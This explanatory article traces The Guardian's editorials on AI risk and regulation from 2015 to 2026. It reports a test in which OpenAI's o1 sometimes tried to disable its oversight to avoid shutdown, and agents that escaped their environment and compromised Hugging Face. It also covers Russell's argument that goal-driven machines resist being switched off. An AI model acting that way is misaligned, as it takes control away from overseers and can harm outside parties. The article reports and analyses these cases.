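# The Guardian's editorials on AI risk and regulation, 2016–2026

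## What are The Guardian's unsigned editorials, and what did they say about AI in the 2010s?

The Guardian is a centre-left British daily newspaper. John Edward Taylor, a cotton merchant, founded it in Manchester in 1821, and since 1936 it has belonged to the Scott Trust, which exists to keep it free from commercial and political interference. Katharine Viner has been its editor since 2015. Besides news and signed comment, the paper publishes unsigned editorials, also known in Britain as leaders, which give the newspaper's own opinion under headings that begin "The Guardian view on…". Since the mid-2010s, some have discussed artificial intelligence (AI), including whether machines could come to think for themselves or even end humanity, which harms matter now, how far to trust the companies that build AI, and what governments should do.

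Guardian columnists answer for their own signed columns, and they often disagree with the editorials and with one another. Editorials in The Observer, The Guardian's Sunday sister paper from 1993 to 2025, appeared on the same website but gave The Observer's opinion, not The Guardian's.

### Whose opinion an editorial gives

In The Guardian (2014), the readers' editor, who handles complaints about the paper's journalism, described how its editorials were written. A team of four senior journalists, called leader writers, reported directly to the editor. The editor or a deputy met them at 11.30 each morning to choose the day's three subjects, and the editor wrote many of the pieces himself. Martin Kettle, a senior leader writer, opposed signing the editorials "because they are the voice of the paper and its editor". In his view, the point was to uphold a certain set of values over a long time.

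Viner gave much the same account five years later, after a Sunday editorial about the former prime minister David Cameron drew complaints and she apologised for it. *How the Guardian is moving on from a misjudged editorial* (Chadwick, 2019) quotes her explanation that a team writes the editorials and its members "agree themes and lines with me in advance", but that nobody senior enough had read the Cameron piece. From then on, either Viner or the deputy editor would see every editorial before it went online. The paper's AI editorials up to January 2019 came out before that rule. An editor had presumably agreed the line of each one, but may not have read every phrase.

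Andrew Brown, a journalist who has written leaders for The Guardian and nearly every other London broadsheet, remembers with pleasure the conversations in which the writers "reached a collective view". He is less respectful about the purpose of leaders. In *What, exactly, is the point of a leader column?*, Brown (2025) argues that ministers hardly ever act on them. He says the people who really use the column are readers without power, and over time it has to give them "a continuous narrative that shows that they have been right all along".

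There are decent grounds for reading a decade of editorials by different writers as a single position, since the editor approves the position and the team intends to keep to it. But a newspaper that wants to look consistent has a motive not to mention its changes of mind. In *The Guardian and Press Reform*, the academic and journalist Brian Cathcart traced the paper's position on press regulation from 2008 to 2018. He found that it went from indifference to demanding wholesale reform and back again, without ever acknowledging the reversals to readers. Cathcart was not neutral, as he had campaigned for the reforms, but his method is sound because anyone can compare dated texts.

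In 2014, the leader writers had usually worked in economics, politics, social affairs or international affairs; the readers' editor did not mention technology or science. They talked to the reporters covering a story but did not reinvestigate big claims in the Guardian's news reports. That is sensible for a budget or an election, but on a technical subject such as AI it makes the editorials depend heavily on what the reporters understood.

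### Existential risk and present harms

Readers need two terms to follow what the Guardian said. *Existential risk* is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an unrecoverable catastrophe. *Present harms* are the damage that AI already does or soon will, such as discrimination, disinformation, lost work and surveillance. The two call for different kinds of evidence. A reporter can find someone whom a faulty program turned down for a job, but nobody can document an extinction in advance, so the case for worrying about one has to rest on argument and forecast.

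That case reached the general press in 2014. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had helped develop the idea of existential risk. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a press briefing from the period, he counted advanced AI among such risks, alongside giant asteroid strikes and all-out nuclear war. In a speech that October, the entrepreneur Elon Musk likened work on AI to "summoning the demon". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". His reasoning, which appears in The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?*, was that such a system, once built, would take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever increasing rate. Writers on the subject often call this runaway moment the *singularity*.

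The Guardian's known response to Hawking's warning was a signed column of 3 December 2014, in which the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued against stalling technological progress. In a revised version, NeuroBanter's *Should we fear the technological singularity?* (2014), Seth advised readers to listen both to those who warn of a singularity and to the enthusiasts, and then to "proceed serenely with the angels". No Guardian editorial has been found on Hawking's warning, or on AI at all from 2010 to 2014.

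### Killer robots and the half-second decision

The earliest known editorial on AI, "Robots as weapons: the human factor", appeared during a United Nations meeting in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, which could choose and attack targets without human intervention. It was almost certainly published in April 2015, in the last months of Alan Rusbridger's editorship, before Viner succeeded him.

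Optimists at the time thought such weapons were 20 to 30 years away. The Guardian wondered whether it was already too late, and took its examples from a 2012 report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch. Germany had an automated system in Afghanistan that detected incoming fire and shot back. South Korea had placed a robot in the demilitarised zone that could detect a person two miles away and kill from that distance. In each case a person had to approve the machine's action, but often had as little as half a second to do so. That is barely within human reaction time and leaves no room for thought, so the person nominally in charge could do little more than press the button.

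The Guardian then conceded that machines had an ethical advantage over soldiers in some ways, because they cannot hate or lie about why they acted. If a drone did wrong, a programmer might in theory reconstruct the exact sequence of inputs that led to the error and correct the program, whereas a human war criminal will lie even to himself. The paper concluded, however, that robots might be autonomous, "but they cannot be morally responsible as humans must be".

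The Guardian wrote about killer robots again in 2017. That August, the heads of more than 100 robotics and AI companies signed an open letter warning the UN about autonomous weapons, according to the World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017).

### "No more human than a shovel"

On 9 March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest living players of the board game Go, in the first game of a match it went on to win 4–1. In an editorial published the same day, "Passing Go", The Guardian (March 2016) flatly denied that the win was a milestone on the way to computers that can do almost anything a human can, though it accepted that it looked like one.

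Part of The Guardian's argument was about what machines are. The Guardian said the most powerful programs were "no more human than a shovel is, or a nuclear submarine", had no feelings and were not moral actors. It argued that no triumph in a complicated game could bring anyone closer to a conscious computer, and that the test of true sentience would be whether a program was "bewildered and frightened by the knowledge of mortality".

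The editorial's tone was more alarmed when it discussed what machines can do. Like the submarine in its comparison, they have no mind, but their power was growing at a rate "that should frighten us all". It suggested that a real alien intelligence, like H. G. Wells's Martians, might be less frightening, because the power of actual AI would go to the firms that paid for it and then to whoever was quick enough to take advantage. It therefore forecast a more unequal society, and it said face recognition could serve repressive regimes. These are concerns about present harms rather than existential risk. The editorial also called the belief that everything worthwhile can be measured and managed "far more damaging to humanity" than AI on its own.

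This is a reasonable account of who holds power over a technology, but it doesn't answer Hawking. His scenario requires only a machine that is good at redesigning itself, not one that fears death or feels anything. Whether AlphaGo was a step towards such a machine depends on its abilities, but The Guardian based its answer on consciousness. It also didn't explain how AlphaGo had learned to play, which is where one would look for evidence either way.

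In another 2016 editorial, "Look out, it's ahead of you", The Guardian was much more open to the idea of a new kind of mind. It allowed that a post-human intelligence might emerge from hybrids of people and computers, and that these hybrids would think in ways no person does. This might happen without anyone noticing, since there would be no launch day on which to raise the alarm. The idea differs from both Hawking's runaway machine and the mindless shovel of "Passing Go".

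### 2018: no godlike computer, and no moment of awakening

Two years later, The Guardian no longer showed that openness. On 16 April 2018 a House of Lords committee published a report on AI. Its message, according to UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), was to put ethics "at the centre of AI's development and use". The Guardian responded that month with "Not a technological problem", which called a wise and godlike computer "a theological construct, not a technological possibility".

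The peers had been more careful than The Guardian. They had discussed the prospect of superintelligent machines, meaning machines far beyond human mental ability, and had decided that the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". They were judging priorities, whereas The Guardian made a claim about what can exist, which is much harder to defend, and the phrase it chose doesn't support that claim. A god is both wise and powerful, but the people who feared superintelligence feared a machine that was powerful without being wise. Ruling out a wise machine therefore counters the hopes for AI without addressing those fears.

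Others objected at the time to setting superintelligence aside. *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a blog post from The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, criticised the Lords' report for leaving it out. The post asked, with some sarcasm, what sort of fantasist would fear superintelligent machines. Its first answer was Hawking, who had died a month earlier.

The Guardian made a fuller argument in June 2018, in a cool response to the principles Google had just published for its use of AI. The editorial's title said that the ethics of AI was about Dr Frankenstein, not his monster. The Guardian objected to the Frankenstein story because the creature comes alive in a single moment, after which its maker can do nothing. In reality, the paper argued, there would be "no such singularity". People would go on building and using AI step by step, and would be involved and responsible throughout.

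This is a better argument than the one about theology because it rests on a specific claim about how the technology develops. It also fits much of our experience with software, which engineers constantly revise and redeploy. Its weakness is the assumption that gradual development stays under control. People can lose control of a process without any dramatic moment, and The Guardian itself had described such a case in 2015, in which the operator with half a second to approve a killing is involved at every step but decides almost nothing.

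The conflict with 2016 is narrower than it first looks. "Look out, it's ahead of you" did not predict a singularity either. It described a hybrid of people and computers emerging gradually and unnoticed, not a godlike machine. A determined defender of the paper's consistency could reconcile these views, except on responsibility. If a post-human intelligence can grow out of interactions between people and machines without anyone noticing, then nobody decided to make it and it is hard to say who is responsible for it, whereas the Frankenstein editorial depends on somebody always being responsible.

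The Guardian's opinions on machine minds shifted from one editorial to the next, sometimes within a year, but it consistently held people responsible for what machines did. In 2015 it said that robots could not be morally responsible. In 2016 it said that programs were not moral actors and that the firms financing them would take the gains. In 2018 it focused on Dr Frankenstein rather than his monster.

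### 2019: software that nobody can read

"Great power, great irresponsibility", of January 2019, still blamed people, but different ones. "Passing Go" had seen the danger as coming mainly from big companies and their profits. Now the paper feared that powerful tools were becoming cheap and would spread to criminals and authoritarian states. Wider access to the technology might even help if the problem is that a few firms hold too much power, but it makes things worse if the problem is criminals with cheap tools. In that case, watching a handful of companies in California will not be enough.

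The other fear in that editorial was the opacity of neural networks, the kind of program behind most recent AI. Such a network relies on a very large number of numerical settings, which training adjusts until the outputs are right, rather than on rules written by a programmer. No particular decision can be traced to a line of code, and an engineer can inspect every number in the network and still be unable to explain why it refused a loan or picked out a face.

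The Guardian's view had changed a great deal since 2015, when it saw an advantage in machines over soldiers because a programmer might trace a wrongful killing back through the inputs and correct the fault. With a neural network, the reason for a decision can remain obscure even when the inputs are on file. A company can then truthfully say that it does not know why its system did what it did. That makes it harder to secure the accountability The Guardian had been asking for all along.

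## How has the paper weighed the danger of extinction against harms already happening?

In January 2019 The Guardian worried about programs whose makers could not explain them. A program can also do exactly what its makers asked and still produce something they never wanted. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has worked on that problem for years and brought it to a wide British audience in the BBC's Reith Lectures in late 2021. In its "spooky science" editorial, published at about the same time, The Guardian took up his worry about whether a machine is really acting for us.

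Russell starts with how engineers normally build AI. They give the machine a fixed objective and let it find the best way to reach it. If they leave out something people care about, the machine has no reason to protect it and may sacrifice it for a slightly better score. A capable machine also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it can't reach its objective once off. Russell proposes building machines that are unsure what people want, which gives them a reason to ask first and to accept being switched off.

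None of this requires a conscious machine, an idea The Guardian had dismissed in 2016 and 2018. One of Russell's everyday examples is a social media system designed to maximise clicks, which learns to show people whatever keeps them clicking. This already does harm, and he thinks the same mistake could be fatal in a far more capable machine. On this account, present harms and existential risk can be the same problem at different scales. But when AI became front-page news in 2023, The Guardian treated them as competing concerns.

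### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree.

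The Guardian (April 2023) responded in "It won't wait, so governments can't". It shared the signatories' alarm at the speed of development and at companies racing to outdo each other. But it argued that focusing on apocalyptic scenarios, such as an AI that refuses to shut down or threatens human existence, "overlooks the pressing ethical challenges that are already evident". Its examples were fake articles, false claims that might end up in court, faulty decisions that nobody can see or challenge, and creative workers who lose their living to programs trained on their own work.

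The Guardian now argued only that other problems should come first, whereas in 2018 it had claimed that a superintelligent machine was impossible. Even so, it was a little unfair to the letter, which raised the questions of whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and automate away jobs, as well as whether people might lose control of civilisation. The letter also called for new regulators, audits, ways to identify AI-generated material, and legal liability for harm. The critics whom The Guardian cited complained more convincingly that talk of powerful future minds draws attention away from the companies and people responsible for today's systems.

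The Guardian rightly doubted that the letter would succeed. It predicted that OpenAI was unlikely to accept voluntary limits that its competitors refused. Six months later, The Guardian (September 2023) reported in a news article that the letter had more than 30,000 signatures but had not produced a pause. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, said executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom".

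On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who did most to develop neural networks, signed it. So did the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement did not commit them to any action. None of the three had signed the much longer pause letter, which would have interrupted their work for half a year.

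There is no known Guardian editorial from 30 May to mid-June 2023 that replies to the statement, only signed columns on the subject. The April editorial had said which problems were more pressing but had not discussed how likely extinction was. A reply to people who ranked AI with nuclear war would have needed some view on that likelihood.

### A real danger and a lot of talk

In November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration that the most advanced models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. The Guardian's editorial on the summit accepted that there was "a credible risk of existential calamity", but it also mocked "grandiloquent fretting about existential risk".

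These two phrases are compatible, because someone can believe that AI may cause human extinction and still object to politicians who warn about it but do little to prevent it. The Guardian was making that complaint, which is, if anything, stronger if the danger is real. Sunak could talk gravely about the end of humanity while asking very little of the companies in the room, and a distant danger suits such a speech because nobody can check next year whether he has dealt with it.

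The Guardian didn't explain how to tell fretting from reasonable concern. It didn't say how probable extinction was or how much of a government's effort the risk deserved, so a reader cannot tell whether ministers were giving it too much attention, or the right amount but taking too little action.

Arguably, the two kinds of danger should also not be set against each other at all, because regulators need the same things to deal with both. Whether the aim is to stop a program from discriminating or to prevent a catastrophe, a regulator needs access to the system, staff who can test it, reports when it goes wrong and the power to keep it off the market. The Guardian had come close to this point in April, when it warned that open source AI, which anyone can copy and alter, would make both kinds of problem worse by making it harder to tackle threats to "social justice or public security".

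The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI catastrophes. Those participants grew more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and disinformation, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about the public, but weaker evidence about ministers, who have limited parliamentary time and money.

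The history of Britain's AI Safety Institute fits The Guardian's worry better. The government set it up around the time of the summit to test advanced models. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or free speech. In that institution, at least, work on severe risks displaced some work on present harms. But ministers chose to narrow its work, and testing a model for dangerous abilities does not prevent someone else from testing it for prejudice.

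AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group based in Berlin, takes a position close to The Guardian's but expresses it with less scorn. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write for the group that they take long-term risks seriously, but object that superintelligence gets outsized attention while highly capable models already need governing. Their complaint is about proportion, which leaves room for rules on both. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, from the American magazine Current Affairs, argues that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophic harm whether or not it causes extinction, and that this is reason enough to ask why private companies have so much power over it. On this view, governments don't have to settle the argument about extinction before they act.

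### From a scenario to a test result

The Guardian was calmer in "The AI conundrum", published in December 2023. It said regulators' most urgent task was to tackle bias in the automated systems that help to run services, diagnose patients and judge job applications. It regarded the accidental collapse of civilisation as still science fiction, but said even a low probability of catastrophe had to be taken seriously. It compared AI with nuclear power and thought AI might be harder to contain, because building a bomb is difficult and expensive while malicious code is easy to copy.

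This goes further than the Bletchley editorial because it gives a reason to care about an unlikely event. But that reason somewhat weakens the case for the paper's order of priorities. If the event would kill everyone, even a small probability of it might outweigh a great many unfair job decisions. The best defence is probably that the most urgent problem need not be the biggest one. In 2023 a regulator could already say what was wrong with a biased hiring program and order the company to fix it, while nobody could yet name a test that would rule out catastrophe.

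In "AI's power, limits, and risks" (December 2024), The Guardian discussed a test by Apollo Research, a British organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. Apollo found that OpenAI's new model o1 sometimes tried to get round human oversight when this helped it to pursue a goal. The paper called this apparent self-preservation creepy, but said it probably came from a system made to optimise outcomes and did not show intentions or awareness.

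The testers' own account was more limited. They had strongly pressed the model to pursue a goal, then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. In the test where o1 expected a shutdown, it tried to disable its monitoring in about one run in 20. Apollo also judged that o1 was not capable enough as an independent agent for such behaviour to end in catastrophe. The Guardian reported what the model had done but left out how rarely it happened and how hard the testers had pushed, two facts that would have made the result less alarming.

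The Guardian's explanation that a machine can resist shutdown because it is optimising for something, without any awareness, is less comforting than it sounds, because this is exactly what Russell had warned about. The editorial did discuss his "gorilla problem", the possibility that people could lose control of their future to cleverer machines as gorillas lost control of theirs to people, and it admitted that controlling such machines might not be possible. In April 2023 the paper had used an AI that refused to shut down as its example of an apocalyptic scenario that diverted attention from real problems. By December 2024, testers had seen a weak and infrequent version of that behaviour.

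The next editorial to mention catastrophe attributed the danger to competition. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly at a much lower cost. "DeepSeek and a global AI race" (The Guardian, January 2025) warned under its headline that "unregulated competition increases the risk of catastrophe". Catastrophe is a broader word than extinction, so this wasn't an endorsement of the extinction statement. But the paper was now using such language itself, without mocking it. It also gave the same reason as the pause letter, that competitors in a race have little incentive to be careful.

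### The resignations of February 2026

The warnings The Guardian considered in February 2026 came from people who had just left AI companies. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures within a week from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, warned in a published resignation letter that "the world is in peril". Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, explained her departure in The New York Times, objecting to the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT.

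In its editorial on the resignations, The Guardian called many such warnings "hazy or naive" but thought some deserved to be taken seriously. That seems fair for this group. Mrinank Sharma's letter described a peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one, and a minister who read it would not learn what to regulate. Hitzig's complaint was far more specific and concerned a present harm, the temptation to exploit what people confide to a chatbot, rather than extinction.

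Some of the departures were hardly warnings, so counting them all as protests about safety overstates how many insiders were alarmed. CNN (2026) reported that two of xAI's co-founders had quit within 24 hours, leaving half of the original group, and that at least five other employees had announced they were leaving. Their reasons were unclear. Musk said he had reorganised the company to speed up its growth and had parted ways with some people.

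Still, unlike the chief executives who signed the extinction statement, people who resign over safety give up money and influence, which makes it more likely that they mean what they say. They could still be wrong about the risk, so The Guardian was sensible to judge the warnings one by one. This was a change from April 2023, when the paper's main test was whether a danger was already evident.

### Claude Mythos and the calls to slow down

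In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it would not release to the public because of its skill at breaking into computers. According to the Guardian's editorial "Anthropic's Claude Mythos" (April 2026), the company said Mythos could find and exploit unknown security flaws by itself, and in principle link them together to take over major operating systems and web browsers. The editorial compared the model to a burglar who could get into any building and empty every safe.

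The Guardian's editorial on Anthropic's Mythos doesn't mention extinction. It thought Mythos had not necessarily created a new kind of threat, since Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had used it and found no flaw that a human couldn't have spotted. But it argued that a machine could now find such flaws quickly and cheaply, which turned "a latent weakness into a systemic risk". The paper also suspected that Anthropic's publicity had shaped the story as much as the technology had, and it doubted whether any private company should control such a capability.

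Mythos does not fit neatly into the contrast The Guardian drew in 2023. An attack on banks or hospitals would be a near-term harm with identifiable victims, yet it could be severe enough to count as a catastrophe. The editorial also undermines some of the paper's mockery of Bletchley, because it shows that the worries of 2023 had left Britain with at least one public body able to examine a dangerous model and report its findings. The editorial says that Britain was the only country outside the United States with which Anthropic had shared Mythos, and that the AI Security Institute was testing it. After seeing the model up close, ministers warned that most businesses were not ready for what was coming.

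Over the summer, people still working at the laboratories began asking for help in slowing down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on a July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories included senior executives. They wanted the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep going at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment means getting a system to pursue what people intend, which had been Russell's concern in 2021. In August, OpenAI's agents had escaped the environment they were meant to stay in and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts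 AI models. OpenAI paused some of its development as a result.

No known Guardian editorial covers the staff statement, the escape or the chief executives' calls for a slowdown. Judging by the known editorials, the paper's position on extinction has not changed since February 2026, although it has grown more worried about severe cyber-attacks.

Other publications have continued the argument. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) wrote in The Intercept, an American news site, that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts people from data centres and AI weapons while executives get extremely rich. This is an angrier version of what The Guardian said in April 2023. A week later, in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, published on the Indian site Newslaundry, X and Sharma (2026) accepted that Altman, Amodei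 and Musk might have selfish reasons for backing a slowdown, but warned that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Their view is closer to the Bletchley editorial, and events in August favour it, because OpenAI's agents did get into Hugging Face, whatever executives stand to gain from talking about loss of control.

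## What rules has it asked for, and what did governments and companies do?

The Guardian had wanted AI regulated for about five years by the time chief executives were asking governments to slow them down in 2026. In April 2018 it had been more relaxed, backing "principles, rather than detailed legislation" in response to the House of Lords report on AI. The peers had similarly recommended a short ethical code and, for the time being, no general AI law. By late 2021 the paper wanted AI regulated "before it's too late".

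No known editorial explains the change, but facial recognition may have contributed to it. In "A danger to democracy", The Guardian (June 2019) warned that police cameras able to identify passers-by could abolish privacy in public places. It quoted the campaign group Liberty, which had called the technology "arsenic in the water supply of democracy". A company's code of ethics does little to protect people from having their faces scanned by police. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which made a detailed law a real option.

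### Clear complaints, vaguer demands

In December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, The Guardian complained that Britain "offers little". It was more specific the following April, when it objected that the government's new white paper, or policy plan, left AI to existing regulators without giving them new powers or money. It thought it unrealistic to expect an overworked body such as the Health and Safety Executive, which polices dangers at work, to deal with AI as well. It also called the 12 months that regulators were given to write guidance "laughable". The Guardian preferred the European Union's approach, a law that would ban some systems and allow large penalties, though it noted that the drafters were struggling to keep up with the technology.

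The Guardian suggested that regulators needed powers, staff and a shorter deadline, but it did not say which powers they needed, which systems the rules should cover or whether Britain needed a new regulator for AI.

The editorial's example of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT also complicates its argument. Italy's privacy regulator imposed the ban under existing data protection law, and within a month OpenAI had changed its privacy notices and returned. Britain had very similar rules, so a determined regulator could take some action without a new act, at least where the problem was personal data. Privacy law would have been much harder to use against a model that helped people write malicious code.

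The January 2025 editorial "AI and public services" was mostly about industrial policy. The Guardian supported Sir Keir Starmer's plan to expand publicly owned computing as a way to avoid leaving all control to the United States and China, and it thought a planned AI growth zone in Oxfordshire made sense. It warned that ministers "must not become boosters" for an industry that did harm as well as good, which was advice about their attitude that they could follow without passing any law.

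By August the paper had become more hostile to Britain's AI plans. In "Britain's AI strategy", The Guardian (August 2025) said they seemed to "outsource sovereignty for phantom efficiency", with British public services supplying the data and the power while American companies took the rewards. The January editorial had supported publicly owned computing, so the two positions are consistent. A month later, The Guardian (September 2025) wanted workers to have a greater say in how employers introduced AI.

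In a February 2026 editorial on the resignations from AI companies, The Guardian called for "strong state regulation". The phrase is firmer than any it used in 2018, but it does not specify what the state should require.

A leader of about 550 words is too short to set out a bill, but the paper sometimes made demands specific enough to check later. In an editorial on facial recognition, The Guardian (May 2026) asked for a better system of redress for people whom police or private guards had misidentified. It wanted ministers to answer a whistleblower's claim that security staff had maliciously added up to 15 innocent people to watchlists, and it wanted proof that the software was free of racial bias. It also reported that the biometrics watchdogs for England and Wales and for Scotland both wanted a new regulator, because they thought the existing data protection authority was not up to the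 job.

### Was Britain left behind?

In a November 2023 editorial on the Bletchley Park summit, The Guardian argued that Rishi Sunak's fear of stifling innovation had made him too hesitant to deal with problems "that Washington and Brussels are already addressing". That was true at the time. Two days before the summit, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order requiring companies that trained the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. In Brussels, negotiators were close to agreeing the AI Act.

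The US lead over Britain lasted less than 15 months, until Donald Trump cancelled the executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order without Congress, and the Guardian had noted in April 2023 that Congress had no comprehensive AI law under way. At the Paris summit of February 2025, the successor to Bletchley, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration.

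The EU's AI law came into force in August 2024. Bans on practices such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour, applied from February 2025, and duties on the makers of general-purpose models followed that August. The rules for high-risk systems, including programs that sort job applicants, were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, in most cases until as late as December 2027. The delay would affect rules on the present harms that The Guardian wanted regulators to tackle first.

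Labour promised in July 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but no such act is known to have followed. Improve the News Foundation, founded by Max Tegmark, who organised the pause letter, summarises the resulting argument between MPs who want binding rules and opponents who say hasty ones would drive developers out of Britain. Bletchley's main result for Britain is the AI Security Institute, which had the expertise to test Claude Mythos in 2026. But The Guardian described its access to the model as granted by Anthropic, and the institute has no legal power to demand a model or keep one off the market.

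American states have gone further than Britain. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). New York's law takes effect in January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

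Trump has tried to stop states from restricting AI. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) cites his executive order seeking to override state AI laws in the name of competitiveness. In an editorial on protests against datacentres, The Guardian (April 2026) noted that the federal government had also threatened to withhold money from states that put too many obstacles in the way of building them. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, called this an attempt to "kneecap the states and let big tech write the rules".

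The Guardian's judgment that Britain lagged on AI regulation has therefore held up better than its comparison with Washington. Britain is still behind the EU. It was behind the White House only briefly, but is now behind three American states.

Sunak argued in October 2023 that it was hard to write sensible laws for something nobody fully understood, and the EU's trouble with its timetable gives him some support. But The Regulatory Review makes the good point that legislators can amend a law once they know more, so they never had to choose between a perfect law and none. The Guardian would presumably agree, although its emphasis on speed in April 2023 made the problem sound simpler than it was.

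The datacentre protests suggested another way of restraining the industry, though planning disputes can't force companies to test their models. The Guardian cited estimates that local opposition had blocked or suspended $156 billion worth of American projects in 2025, while companies such as Amazon and Microsoft were driving a $710 billion building programme for 2026. Many of the protesters were Trump voters worried about electricity bills and water. The paper told Silicon Valley to treat the protests as a warning from citizens who wanted to "take back control". Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) supports that reading, describing the local disputes as a proxy for wider anxiety about jobs and daily life. It adds that technology leaders were putting tens of millions of dollars into political campaign groups to shape AI policy, far more than the employee-led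 groups on the other side could spend.

### Would OpenAI restrain itself?

The Guardian predicted in April 2023 that OpenAI was "unlikely to agree to voluntary restraints spurned by competitors". That July, OpenAI agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House. It promised, among other things, to have its models tested for security risks before release, to share information about dangers and to develop ways of marking AI-generated material.

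Six other companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, made the same promises that day. OpenAI's main competitors had not rejected the restraints, so the condition in the forecast was never met and OpenAI's promises don't show that the forecast was wrong. The commitments also required little. None of them obliged a company to stop training more powerful models, which the pause letter had asked all the laboratories to do together.

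The Guardian's forecast faced a harder test in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its development after the break-in at Hugging Face. The pause is the best evidence against the forecast, because the company made a real sacrifice. But OpenAI was responding to an accident of its own, which is a more pressing reason to stop than an open letter.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not think such pauses could replace a common standard. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes his hope that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace "until shared safety bars are established", and his view that governments should make international coordination a top priority, which Sloan thought would be difficult. Axios quoted the US Treasury's response that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". This is The Guardian's forecast about OpenAI applied to a country, and it helps explain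 why the newspaper wanted governments to make the rules. It also shows a gap in that position, since a British law would not bind an American or Chinese competitor.

### Promises about weapons

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. It promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. The Guardian called the principles "little more than a smokescreen".

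Google acted on its principles at first. It let the drone contract lapse, and in October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit them. In February 2025, however, it deleted the pledge on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained the change by saying that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security.

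The Guardian was wrong to suggest that Google would carry on as before despite its principles, but it was right not to rely on them, because Google had written them and could delete them without anyone's permission. Two months before it criticised Google, the paper had preferred principles to detailed legislation, and the episode is evidence against that view.

In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep its promises by seeking assurances that the American armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) reported that the armed forces had used Claude in their attack on Iran even though Trump had told federal agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic. An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label in September by two votes to one, and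 Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case" (October 2026).

The Guardian usually asks the state to control the companies, but in this case the company wanted the limits, which complicates that view. "Strong state regulation" protects against military misuse only if the law also binds the government.

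The Guardian's March 2026 editorial on the Iran conflict, "AI in war", saw governments as part of the problem. It argued that the forerunners of autonomous weapons were already changing how armies fought, and that human control risked becoming "an afterthought or a mere formality". The paper had made nearly the same point in 2015 about an operator with half a second to approve a shot. By 2026, the kind of decision had changed. Craig Jones, an expert on military lawyers at Newcastle University, told The Guardian that AI was now recommending what to attack, in some ways faster than "the speed of thought". A person who approves each recommendation may still have no time to check whether it is right.

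### Who controls OpenAI, and can it pay its way?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. It later set up a company to raise money, but capped what investors could earn and left the non-profit's board in charge. In November 2023 that board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The Guardian feared that OpenAI would become an ordinary profit-driven firm.

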